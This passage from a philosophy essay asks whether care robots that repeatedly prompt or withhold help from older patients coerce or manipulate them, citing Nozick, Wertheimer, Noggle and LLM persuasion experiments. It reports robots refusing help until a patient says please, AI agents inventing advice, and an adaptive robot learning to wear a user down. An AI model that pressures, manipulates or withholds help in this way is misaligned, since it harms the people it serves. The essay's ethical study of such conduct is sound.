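Linder's more practical complaint is that most persuasive technology offers no reasons or arguments. In Spahn's main example, a Honda hybrid car, the light behind the speedometer turns from green to blue when the driver wastes fuel, and the driver has to supply the argument. The prompt "Come to the window" doesn't give a reason either. But this is a fault in particular devices, and a designer can correct it by having the robot give reasons for its prompts.

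Accepting a refusal requires more of a robot than giving a reason, which even a leaflet can do. Nickel and Spahn require that both parties might adjust their position during the conversation, so Marie would have to be able to win the argument. Her "no" must have an effect, so either the robot drops the request or it passes her objection to a nurse who can change the plan. That does not seem to require a machine with an inner life. Draper and Sorell's point that a robot cannot appreciate the purpose of a walk is still an objection to its offers of solidarity, but not to the sentence about the swelling.

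The speaker does matter for whether Marie should *believe* the reason, because she cannot check her leg against last week's figure herself. Nickel and Spahn observe that people test whether someone is trustworthy partly by saying what they want and seeing whether the other person adapts. Jacobs notes that technology does not by nature respond to people as a person would, so designers have to decide how it should respond. If Marie tells the robot that walking hurts and it repeats the invitation unchanged, she has some reason to doubt that it serves her interests.

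### Robots that can answer objections

Robots that run on language models can now hold an open conversation, so researchers can test whether a robot could persuade anyone, which the focus groups doubted. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, connected Pepper, a humanoid robot, to GPT-4 Turbo and tested it on 12 people with an average age of 29. Each participant divided 100 Swiss francs among invented charities, 20 lessons among school subjects and 400 grams among the ingredients of a meal. After each decision, the robot argued for the option that had received the least. Participants could question the robot before deciding again.

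Participants moved towards the robot's suggestion in 22 of 36 cases, most often over the meal (9 of 12). The robot nearly always gave reasons, briefly at first and at more length if someone asked. Yet Vonschallen and colleagues found no sign that it had changed people's broader attitudes to the topics. With 12 participants they could easily have missed a change, and someone can reallocate ten francs without changing their view of charity. One participant did not find the robot persuasive at all and still followed all three of its suggestions. That participant seems to have complied without being convinced, though this may have been politeness in a laboratory where nothing was at stake.

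Several participants found the arguments too generic. One said, "with common sense, I could have figured that out on my own". Marie might say the same if a robot told her again that walking is good for the circulation. The robot also misheard something in 39% of the remarks it processed, and nobody could interrupt it. These faults are already dated, because Vonschallen and colleagues have since built a version that people can interrupt and that answers within a second, and language models have improved greatly since the 2024 experiment.

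Better software will not by itself change what people instruct a robot to do. The researchers had told Pepper to stick to its position without compromise. It always argued for the least favoured option, so it could defend health care with one person and the environment with the next. Each argument might have been sound, but no participant could have convinced the robot, so the conversations fell short of what Nickel and Spahn ask for. In one conversation, Pepper carried on after two clear rejections. In two others, it did not press its case even when the participant asked for its opinion. Since Pepper did not reliably follow its instruction to persist, a designer who tells such a robot to stop after a refusal should test whether it does.

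To answer Marie's own objections, a robot also needs specific knowledge. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with a chat agent based on GPT-4, without a robot body. The agent had more influence when it had detailed information about the choices, such as descriptions of the training plans. Without that information, it sometimes made up its advice. Marie could be seriously hurt if a robot invented a fall-proof route to her window.

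Giving the agent information about the user also made it more influential. Some of this information, such as transcripts of earlier conversations, is what a considerate persuader would want to remember. But the agent also received a measure of how readily each person tends to conform, which indicates who is likely to give way without giving anyone a reason to act. The experiment did not separate the effect of this measure from that of the other information, so it may have contributed nothing. The influence worked mainly by improving people's attitude to the agent, which improved their attitude to its message. By Smids's definition this could still be persuasion, but it differs considerably from people simply weighing better arguments.

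These results partly address the focus groups' doubt, since a robot can now do much of the work of finding out why Marie won't walk and replying to her. The nurse may still have to change the plan when Marie has a good reason to refuse. A robot with a language model can also repeat itself less noticeably than the old one could. It can word its hourly invitation six different ways without giving Marie a new reason to walk.

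## Coercion: whether repetition can amount to a threat

Under Draper and Sorell's norm, a robot is no longer persuading Marie if it has run out of reasons but keeps inviting her to the window. That alone does not make it coercive. The third step of the argument requires an account of coercion that covers a robot that only makes requests.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, because people speak of coercion by armed robbers, advertisers and their own parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses a narrower sense that excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and "wheedling". The robot's 17:00 prompt, with its cheerful "Come on, Marie", is very close to wheedling. But the entry excludes wheedling only to limit its topic, so the exclusion doesn't show that repeated asking could never work as a threat.

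John Stuart Mill drew a more useful distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person's own good could justify reasoning with him, persuading him or entreating him, but not compelling him or "visiting him with any evil in case he do otherwise". The robot's sixth prompt is an entreaty, but it is also such an evil if Marie finds it unpleasant and it comes only because she stayed in her chair.

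### Nozick's conditional threat

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slightly simplified version, one person (P) coerces another (Q) into not doing something (A) if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
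4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

For Marie, A is staying in her chair and the consequence is more prompts. In the original case she stays seated, so the fifth condition is not met and the robot has at most tried to coerce her. Some philosophers therefore distinguish coercion, which has to succeed, from coerciveness, which is a feature of the attempt. Coerciveness is the more useful concept for a robot designer, since whether Marie gives in on a particular afternoon may depend on little more than her mood.

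The sixth condition excludes some cases in which she gives in. Suppose she gets up because the face on the robot's tablet looks worried and she doesn't like to disappoint it. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, describes someone who obeys a threat only to avoid upsetting the person who made it. Nozick would not call that coercion, because the threatened consequence doesn't affect the decision.

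It is less clear that the robot communicates a threat. It asks Marie a question and never says that it will keep asking until she moves. On the first afternoon she doesn't know what will happen if she refuses, but by the third week she knows it will keep asking, as well as if it had told her. Nozick discusses a similar case in which someone silently arranges matters so that an act will plainly have bad consequences. According to the handout, much depends on whether they did so to prevent the act.

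Motive also separates threats from warnings. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail is giving a warning, because the teacher would fail him anyway and isn't doing it to discourage laziness. "If you don't walk, your leg will swell" is also a warning. "If you don't walk, I'll ask again at three" could be either. If the designer chose three o'clock because Marie might feel better by then, her irritation is a side effect. If the designer chose it because irritation gets people out of their chairs, the prompt works as a threat, because it is meant to make staying put less pleasant.

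So two robots could run the same schedule and only one of them would be making a threat, depending on the designer's motive. Observers cannot see that motive directly, but they can find some evidence of it in the design. A designer who hoped to catch Marie at a better moment would space out the prompts and would not object to a button that silenced them for the rest of the day.

### The baseline

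A threat and an offer can have the same form. "Walk and I'll be quiet, stay and I'll keep asking" could be either, depending on what Marie could otherwise have expected, which philosophers call the baseline. A proposal is a threat if its less welcome option leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it does not. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which is ambiguous because "expected" can mean what we predict or what we think is right.

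Nozick illustrated the difference with the example of a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since the slave would otherwise be beaten, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

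Marie's situation is far milder but has the same structure. If the robot always asks eight times a day, she expects eight prompts, and stopping in return for a walk looks like an offer. If she is entitled to some peace after saying no, the same policy is a threat. She would presumably prefer the second baseline, so Nozick would count the policy as a threat. But if she had agreed beforehand to eight invitations a day, the two baselines would coincide and the policy would not be a threat.

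David Zimmerman, who thinks some offers can coerce, proposed a different baseline, the situation the person would be in without the proposer's interference. In Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a pittance to a destitute islander after preventing the islander from building a boat and leaving. This baseline fits the robot rather well, because the robot offers Marie quiet that she would already have if it left her alone.

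### Wertheimer's two conditions

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard treatment, sets two conditions for coercion. The proposer must indicate that he will make the other person worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights. Because a threat can be too minor to coerce, she must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Wertheimer's first condition makes coercion a moral notion, because applying it requires deciding what people owe each other. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, explains the appeal of this view with two cases. In one, a private pharmacist charges a fair $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. In the other, a public pharmacist who should dispense the medicine for free demands $50 for it. Both customers must pay or go without, but only the second seems to have been coerced, apparently because that customer had a right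 to free medicine.

On this view, whether the robot threatens Marie depends on whether she has a right to be left alone once she has refused. Sorell and Draper hold that assistive technology should enter people's homes only with their consent, because the homes are theirs. Their position supports such a right but doesn't prove it, because Marie agreed to have the robot, and people who accept help at home usually put up with some suggestions they dislike.

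Other philosophers think we can recognise coercion without first settling who has which rights. Garnett argues that both sides are describing something real. Calling an act coercive can mean that it wrongs someone, and Wertheimer's kind of account is broadly correct about that sense. It can also mean that a person is subject to someone else's will, which is bad for them even if nobody's rights have been violated. In one of Garnett's examples, someone is desperately in love with a partner who threatens to leave unless they give up their religious community. Nobody has a right to be loved, but many people would still call the ultimatum coercive.

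This second sense may be nearer to what Draper and Sorell had in mind. If Marie spends her afternoons getting up and sitting down whenever the robot's schedule makes it easiest, she is following the nurse's plan for her day instead of her own. That would be bad for her even if every prompt were permissible. But how bad would be a matter of degree, and a mild schedule would be only mildly bad. Using this sense, the third step would support a weaker conclusion than the word "coercion" suggests.

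Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts of coercion both depend heavily on the person who receives the threat. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, distinguishes accounts that explain coercion by how that person's situation changes from those that look at the coercer. Anderson takes the second approach and ties coercion to a power to enforce one's decisions, typically by force, violence or the threat of them. A robot that can only talk has no such power, so on this view the third step fails.

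### Coercive technology

In *The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology* (2012), Smids applies similar ideas to devices. A coercive technology controls its users by direct force or a credible threat, while a manipulative one controls them through influences they are unaware of. Both make the resulting change involuntary. To judge whether someone acted voluntarily, Smids considers whether outside influences controlled them and whether they acted intentionally.

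A worn-down Marie is awkward to place here. She walks intentionally and knows exactly why she is doing it, so the robot has not manipulated her in Smids's sense. It hasn't pushed her either. Unless its pattern of asking amounts to a credible threat, she has acted voluntarily, though most people would hesitate to say so without qualification. (This is the sort of case that the term "manipulative pressure" is meant for.)

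Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, classify influences by how they affect a person's will and whether the influencer's intentions are open. Rational persuasion and coercive threats are both open, but persuasion changes the will, while a threat goes against it without changing it. Repetition that wears someone down looks more like a threat than persuasion, because Marie still wants to stay in her chair as she walks to the window. This similarity alone does not show that the pressure is strong enough to coerce.

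### What a refusal costs

If the prompts stop only when Marie complies, every refusal has an unpleasant consequence. This could get her to comply without changing her mind about whether the walk is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that walking to the window would cause her 5 units of discomfort and fear, after subtracting any good she thinks it would do her. Each further prompt would cause her 1 unit of irritation, and the robot has eight prompts left to give today.

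| The robot's rule | Cost if she walks now | Cost if she stays | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight more prompts unless she walks | 5 | 8 | Walks |
| Two more prompts unless she walks | 5 | 2 | Stays |
| Eight more prompts whatever she does | 13 | 8 | Stays |
| No more prompts whatever she does | 5 | 0 | Stays |

Marie's view of walking is the same in every row. She walks only under the first rule, where walking saves her 3 units. The third rule gives her just as many prompts, but she doesn't walk because walking wouldn't stop them. Her decision therefore depends on both the number of prompts and whether walking ends them.

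The idea that repeated prompts wear a person down also needs qualifying. Under the first rule, once Marie has sat through four prompts, only four remain, and she would mind those less than walking. If she knows the schedule and minds each prompt equally, she will give in early or not at all. Someone who holds out for six prompts and gives in at the seventh must be in a different position. Each prompt may irritate her more than the last, or the robot may have no limit, so that she can see no end to the prompts. A limit therefore reduces the pressure in two ways, because it allows fewer prompts and because each refusal brings the end nearer.

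This suggests a test for when Marie gets up, which is whether she would still comply if the prompts were going to stop whatever she did. A reminder passes this test, because when the robot tells her it is time for her antibiotic, she would take it even if the robot were about to go silent for the day. Good reasons also pass, because if the news about her swollen leg has convinced her, she will walk whether or not the robot brings it up again. But if she would sit back down on learning that no more prompts were coming, she was walking to make them stop.

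Researchers could test why users comply with repeated prompts to walk by having the robot tell half of them, "I won't ask again today," and comparing how many in each half then walk. If far fewer people walked after hearing this, it would suggest that many in the other half were walking to stop the prompts.

Failing the test doesn't prove coercion, however. People sometimes answer a phone just to stop it ringing, and nobody thinks the phone has coerced them. The test shows what moved Marie, as Nozick's sixth condition requires, but not that the pressure was wrongful or hard to resist.

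### Is the cost too small?

Eight polite questions put far less pressure on someone than a robber's gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would hesitate to say a trivial threat had coerced someone, even if she acted to avoid it. Nozick's conditions, as the handout *Coercion* gives them, require the threatened consequence to make the act "substantially less eligible". Wertheimer would say that Marie has a reasonable alternative, which is to stay seated and put up with the annoyance. In the illustration, walking is less unpleasant for her than staying seated, but that doesn't make it her only reasonable choice.

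A defender of the third step could reply that what counts as reasonable depends on what is demanded. The threat of a beating may leave someone no choice but to sign a contract, though not to commit murder. A walk to the window is a small demand, so perhaps a small threat is enough to coerce someone into it. But the demand isn't small for someone who is afraid of falling, and when it is small, giving in does little damage.

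A better reply is that small burdens add up and that people differ. Eight prompts a day are 56 a week, and they continue indefinitely. A prompt that burdens Marie by 1 unit might be far worse for someone who is in pain, cannot leave the room or has just fallen asleep. Nobody should have to endure a robot that wakes her every half hour through the night until she takes a tablet, and she might well have no reasonable choice but to take it. Repetition can therefore satisfy both of Wertheimer's conditions, but only when the prompts add up to a real harm. Asking someone several times a day whether she would like to see the garden falls far short of that, and for such schedules the objection succeeds. Joel Feinberg's scale of pressure, which includes degrees below coercion, suits them better.

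### Can she switch it off?

If Marie can silence the robot, she can refuse and avoid the consequence, so the threat no longer pressures her. Critics of the third step are right about this whenever the switch is easy to use and using it has no drawbacks. But Marie's robot also carries her water and reminds her about her antibiotics. If switching it off means losing this help, she has replaced one bad consequence with another. She might also worry about what the nurse will think of a gap in the record.

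Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) argue in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that users should always be able to start or stop a robot's assistance by a button, a phone or a spoken command. They were discussing help with washing and using the toilet, but Spahn wants the same for persuasive devices. Felber and colleagues concede that such controls require skills some users lack. For Marie, the useful control would stop the walking prompts and leave everything else running.

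### Who is doing the threatening?

On Nozick's account, coercion requires someone who aims at a result, and a robot presumably has no aims. But, as with persuasion, a person behind the machine decided that it should ask again after a refusal. Sætra and Mills count something as interference with liberty only if it is morally attributable to human beings. A rock blocking a path takes away someone's liberty only if a person put it there to block the path. By the same reasoning, the robot's prompts are interference by the designer or the nurse.

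Sætra and Mills add that negligence can cause interference without anyone intending it. A likely example is a programmer who set no limit on repetitions because nobody had thought about it. On Nozick's account such a robot threatens no one, since nobody chose the repetition in order to make refusal worse. But each refusal would still make things worse for Marie, and the people who failed to set a limit would still be responsible for that.

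### Seat belts: a buzzer and a lock

American drivers once had a much blunter version of Marie's robot. Brey (2006), in *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology*, describes how, for a short period in the mid-1970s, federal law required cars that would not start unless people fastened their seat belts. Sensors detected whether someone was in a seat, and a buzzer sounded if that person's belt was undone.

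The buzzer only repeats itself, without giving a reason, until the driver complies. The ignition interlock, a lock on the starter, takes away something the driver needs. A driver who belts up only to end the noise and one who belts up only to start the car would both fail the test about prompts or its equivalent. But Wertheimer's second condition separates them, because most people could drive to work with the buzzer sounding if they were stubborn enough, while nobody can drive a car that won't start.

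Drivers hated the interlock. Many had it removed illegally, some argued in court that it violated their civil liberties, and the government repealed the law. Brey doesn't think a device is wrong just because it is unpopular. In Brey's view, such measures can be justified if they serve a greater good that milder means have failed to achieve, they don't violate basic rights, and the public has had a say in their design.

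If the interlock was justified in this way, Wertheimer's account has the odd implication that it did not coerce drivers, even though it gave them no choice, because they had no right to drive unbelted and so lost nothing they were entitled to. Garnett gives the similar example of a fair law against drunk driving, which many people regard as coercive even though it wrongs nobody. It seems more natural to call the interlock coercive and then ask whether the lives it might save justified the coercion.

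The interlock also worked badly. Brey, drawing on the design writer Donald Norman, reports that it often failed, buzzed for no reason, and mistook heavy packages on the seat for unbelted passengers. People found they could leave the belts permanently buckled and stuff them under the seat. Brey describes protest and evasion but gives no figures for any increase in belt use, so we can't tell from his account whether the pressure worked on the drivers who put up with it.

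Norman called devices like this forcing functions, and Lockton (2005), in *Everyday things & persuasive technology*, quotes his advice that a good one "distinguishes legitimate violations from illegitimate ones". Marie's robot also has difficulty making this distinction, because it registers only whether she has moved. She could also do what the drivers did and learn how little she has to move to keep it quiet. Lockton adds that most of the design features in the paper, which all control what users can do, would count as coercive under the definition of B. J. Fogg, who founded the study of persuasive technology at Stanford.

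### Robots that withhold help

A care robot can work like the interlock. Felber and colleagues mention the worry that someone might program a robot to refuse all other tasks until the patient has taken her medicine. Such a robot needs to ask only once. If it normally brings her water and now won't, she is worse off than she had reason to predict and probably worse off than she ought to be. If she can't fetch the water herself, she has no reasonable choice but to take the medicine. Joan McGregor, who explains coercion by unequal bargaining power, requires that the weaker party depend on the stronger and that the stronger be able to influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil. Both conditions are met when a thirsty patient can get water only from the robot.

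Who owns the robot may matter, just as it mattered which pharmacist was asking for $50. A person who bought the robot has a stronger claim to its help than one who borrowed it from a hospital on certain terms. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll with 325 responses about two cases. One concerned an alcoholic, and the other a stroke patient who ordered his robot to bring him junk food against medical advice. In both, who owned the robot made a significant difference to what respondents thought it should do.

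Draper and Sorell (2014) are more open to withholding help than their sentence about coercion suggests. In *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, they consider a robot that fetches Marie only a limited number of drinks, so that she has to get some herself. They compare this with physiotherapy, which can look callous because it often has to hurt. They say it is justified if the patient benefits overall, the therapist minimizes the harm, and the patient has agreed to both the aim and the method. They also see a role for "persistence in the encouragement of elementary kinds of physiotherapy" under a plan to which the user consents.

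If consent changes the baseline, this is consistent with their objection to wearing people down. A user who agreed to a plan in which the robot fetches six drinks and she earns two has agreed to the robot refusing to fetch a seventh. Marie has agreed to a robot, but nothing in the case shows that she agreed to be denied water. She makes her view of the nurse's plan fairly clear by sending the robot to the kitchen alone.

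### Nina's robot

The clearest case of withheld help in the ACCOMPANY focus groups was Nina's. She is 70 and has mostly recovered from a stroke two years ago, but she has been irritable and demanding since. Her daughter dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to go on working for her, though she is usually polite to her friends. When she asks for something sharply, her Care-O-bot encourages her to say please and thank you, and won't help until she does. Nina is furious and wants it reprogrammed.

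All three kinds of group responded in similar ways. Some participants worried that the stroke had caused Nina's rudeness, and thought that if it had, people should tolerate it and the robot should do as she asked. Others noticed that she could be polite when she chose. Some approved of the robot's refusals if she could control herself, either because she would keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter, or because they thought rudeness was wrong whatever its target. One older person in Britain would have kept the programming permanently.

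Many participants pointed out that a machine can't be hurt. "The robot won't suffer from it," said a Dutch informal carer, and a Dutch formal carer thought the robot would be ideal for getting rid of aggression safely. Some participants rejected the idea of a robot correcting an adult. An older person in Birmingham did not think a robot should treat someone of 70 "as if they're a naughty child". Draper and Sorell observe that coercive behaviour by humans in the other scenarios did not provoke the same reaction, so at least part of the objection was to being managed by a machine.

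There was also a practical fear that the robot might not be able to tell a rude request from an urgent one, since a frightened person who needs help quickly is unlikely to say please. A car's seatbelt alarm makes a similar mistake when it treats a heavy package as a passenger, but the consequences here would be worse.

Whether the robot coerces Nina depends on what it deprives her of. Nozick discussed a man who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." According to the handout, Nozick did not think this was coercion, because speaking again would fail to achieve its purpose but would not leave the other person worse off. If Nina shouts for a cup of tea and the robot ignores her, she is also no worse off than if she had said nothing. But this holds only for a single request. If she relies on the robot for most of what she needs, it is making her daily care conditional on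 her manners, and she is worse off than someone who gets help without conditions.

Draper and Sorell defend the programming within limits. They think the robot is more than a servant, because it is there by agreement to help with rehabilitation, and sick people are normally expected to cooperate with efforts to help them recover. They accept that encouraging good manners is more controversial than encouraging exercise. They also suggest that standing up to Nina may be the wrong job for a robot, and that her daughter and cleaners should do it themselves.

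The participants' worry about the stroke also bears on whether the robot coerces Nina. A threat works by giving someone a reason to choose differently. If Nina cannot help how she speaks, she cannot choose to meet the robot's condition, and she goes without help each time her voice is sharp. That would not be coercion on Nozick's account, since she never gives in, but it could easily be worse for her than coercion.

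## Nagging: pressure that falls short of coercion

Most people would say that a robot that keeps inviting Marie to the window is nagging her, and one of the older people in Birmingham used that word. Nagging is persistence that has become tiresome to its recipient, and philosophers usually class it as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten things Irving might do to change Tonya's plans once his reasons have failed, and the seventh is to nag her continually. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) gives a similar list that includes "wearing the other down", which is almost exactly what Draper and Sorell feared a robot might do.

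If nagging is manipulation, critics can object to persistent robots without showing that the robots' scheduled prompts contain a threat. But this classification needs defending, because nagging does not fit well with two of the best-known theories of manipulation.

### Why nagging is an awkward case

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate to steer a patient towards an operation, but it fits nagging badly because nagging is hard to miss. Radim Belohrad argues instead that manipulators always hide their real aim, even if their influence is visible. His account doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager is open about the aim as well.

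Jacobs adopts a definition of manipulation as hidden influence for persuasive technology. For Jacobs, persuasion must not significantly burden any option, and coercion requires a threat that the person cannot resist. A robot that openly makes refusal tiresome but still possible is therefore not persuading, coercing or manipulating. Jacobs's categories don't cover this kind of influence, which a tireless machine is good at.

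The other theory treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as Iago does when he feeds Othello's jealousy. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that pressure often involves no such trickery. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He can manipulate her without giving her any false belief or unsuitable feeling. Noggle accepts that nagging is a problem for such theories, writing in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) that it does not seem to involve deception and that it can work on people who know what is happening.

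A designer could add secrecy or trickery to a nagging robot. If its software learned that Marie gives in most often around four o'clock, when she is tired, and moved its invitations to that time, she would notice the invitations but not know the reason for their timing. The "worry" on its screen might make her feel guilty about nothing. Both features would be manipulative under these theories, but the robot would nag just as much without them.

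### The pressure account

A third group of philosophers says that pressure can itself be manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view in their 1986 book on informed consent. They imagine a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug. The doctor makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the patient feels intimidated and agrees to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and colleagues place such cases between persuasion and coercion and count them as manipulation.

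Joel Feinberg ranks ways of getting people to act on a scale that runs from compulsion proper through compulsive pressure, coercion proper, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. The robot's first invitation is a simple request. Feinberg draws the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion, so some manipulation may count as forcing. Draper and Sorell's wide definition of coercion is similar, since it might include some forms of manipulation.

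For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, influence becomes manipulative when its main purpose shifts from convincing someone in good faith to getting their assent through calculated pressure. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist them. In the day of six prompts, the robot never comes close to coercion, but it becomes manipulative at 14:00, when it stops answering Marie's objections, provided that its designer meant the repetition to pressure her.

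Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among several. But nagging fits awkwardly with another common way of distinguishing manipulation from coercion. Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and perverts the way she decides between them. Repeated prompts interfere with an option, because staying in the chair now brings more prompts. By Raz's distinction, nagging works much like coercion and differs from it mainly in strength, which may help explain why Draper and Sorell chose the word.

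Cohen thinks that the strength of pressure is a poor guide to whether it is coercive. You might find a bored rich man's offer of a million dollars for your shoes far harder to resist than a gang member's threat to beat you up unless you hand them over, yet most people would say that only the gang member is coercing you. Cohen adds that philosophers disagree about where manipulation ends. Some say it ends when the pressure becomes irresistible, and others say it ends when responsibility for the act passes to the person applying the pressure. These points may differ.

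The two criteria can easily conflict when a robot does the prompting. Suppose Marie gets up at the seventh prompt, only to stop the robot from asking, and falls. She could have resisted, so by the first criterion the robot did not coerce her. But many people would hold the designer largely responsible for the fall, which by the second criterion counts in favour of calling the prompting coercion.

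### Why people give in

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that a person who yields to pressure she is able to resist is making a mistake. Trickery leads its target into a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure leads to weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The nagged person reacts to a small unpleasantness as if it were a large one, because giving in brings immediate relief. If the unpleasantness were large enough to justify giving in, she would not be making a mistake, and Noggle would not call the pressure manipulative.

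This implies, oddly, that a robot with a gentler schedule of prompts can be manipulative when a harsher one is not. If one walk is as unpleasant for Marie as five prompts, she makes a mistake when she walks to avoid two prompts but not when she walks to avoid eight. Noggle could reply that the harsher robot does a different wrong, closer to coercion, and that fewer people would give in to the gentler one. Both points seem fair, but they don't much help a designer who wants to know how many prompts are too many.

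Michael Cholbi's *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* offers an explanation based on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that shrinks with each use. On this view, people who have had to control themselves all morning have less willpower in the afternoon, so they are easier to manipulate. Cholbi notes that manipulators can exploit this by creating surroundings that deplete willpower. Living with a robot that constantly repeats its requests might have this effect.

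Ego depletion would give the second step of the argument a mechanism, so the evidence for it matters. Since Cholbi wrote in 2014, two large collaborations have failed to find the effect. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people. Those who had first done a task requiring self-control performed only 0.04 standard deviations worse afterwards, with a margin of error that included zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 3,531 people across 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which was also not significant. Its data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of roughly the size the researchers had assumed.

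The newest large test did find ego depletion. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the earlier tasks had been too easy. They had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding exercise in looking away from things that catch the eye, then measured how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations and hardly varied between samples. Defenders of the theory had already declared its replicability well established in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), though they now stress longer tasks and describe people as conserving energy rather than running out of it.

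Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the new result convincing but thinks it shows ordinary tiredness. Tired people become less *willing* to make an effort, not unable to. Inzlicht also denies that the result vindicates the many older studies in which people exerted themselves for only a few minutes.

So research on ego depletion gives little support to the idea that spaced prompts drain the will. Saying "no" to a robot takes Marie a few seconds, and then she has an hour or more to herself. That is much closer to the brief tasks that had no effect than to forty minutes of unbroken concentration. A robot that prompted her for half an hour without a pause might tire her. Pain or a bad night might also tire her, and a robot could take advantage of that.

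It is also unclear whether tiredness would make Marie more or less likely to comply. Walking to the window takes more effort than staying in the chair, so if Inzlicht is right, she should be less likely to get up when tired. Tiredness would help a robot only where complying is easier than continuing to refuse, as when it asks her to swallow a tablet or touch "yes" on its screen. Even this is a guess, because these experiments did not measure whether people give in to requests. People may give in for other reasons, such as mounting irritation or the belief that the prompts will never stop.

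### Giving in for the sake of peace

Cohen's more basic objection to Noggle is that giving in to a nag can be sensible. In one example, you don't want to go camping. While the two of you are discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. You decide, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. Cohen says your partner has manipulated you even though you have made no mistake.

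In another example, someone dithers over a choice whose outcome everybody can foresee. A friend, worried that the chance will pass, rushes and prods them until they shout that they will take the obvious option. The friend pressures them, but only into the choice they would have made anyway. If Marie had been meaning for days to go for a walk, the robot's pestering might do the same for her.

Cohen also argues that being willing to give way to others, even when it does not look strictly rational, is part of living with people, because they sometimes see things that we don't and cannot explain them at the time. This is persuasive when applied to a spouse or an experienced nurse, but much less so for a robot that prompts on a timer, whether or not it has detected anything.

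Suppose Marie thinks it over and decides that a slow walk to the window is a fair price for a quiet afternoon. Noggle seems right that her will has not failed her. But then the complaint about the robot should not depend on her having failed, and on Noggle's account it does, at least if the complaint is manipulation. Cohen's view fits the case better, because it leaves Marie's judgement intact and still allows us to object to what the robot did to get her out of the chair. (The two are still arguing. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen reply to each other.)

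### Good arguments that nobody wants

A robot running on a language model could come back every hour with a new, sound argument for walking, even after Marie has told it that she does not want to hear any more. It would give her a reason each time, so this looks like persuasion.

Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness suggests what is wrong with the robot's endless arguments. Baron treats manipulativeness as an Aristotelian vice of excess, concerning how much, when and for what ends we try to influence other people. The opposite vice is holding back when we ought to speak up, for example by letting a drunken guest drive home. The robot clearly errs on the side of excess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a human version of this case to object to defining manipulation by excess, since someone who pesters you with good arguments is overdoing it but does not seem to be manipulating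 you.

That is right if Marie is moved by the arguments, or by nothing at all. But she may get up only because she cannot face another argument. Then the content of the arguments made no difference, and they put pressure on her just as a buzzer would. Whether the robot persuaded her or wore her down therefore depends on why she got up, which we could not learn from the robot's transcript. An advantage of Baron's account here is that the robot is at fault either way, because Marie had the right to decide and had asked it to stop.

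### A robot with no motive of its own

Kligman and Culver define manipulation by the influencer's main intent, and Noggle's theories also concern what the influencer is trying to do. Werner (2024) discusses this approach in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* and considers Noggle's version the most significant. This approach is harder to apply to machines. *Introduction and overview of chapters*, which opens a volume on online manipulation, questions whether it makes sense to ask *who* manipulated us when an algorithm did the influencing.

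When a robot follows a fixed schedule, the person who wrote the schedule can answer for it. A robot that adjusts its own schedule is a harder case. Suppose its developer lets it try different intervals and keep whichever produces the most walks, and with Marie it settles on every forty minutes. That interval works because it wears her down, but nobody decided to do that, and perhaps nobody knows that this is the reason.

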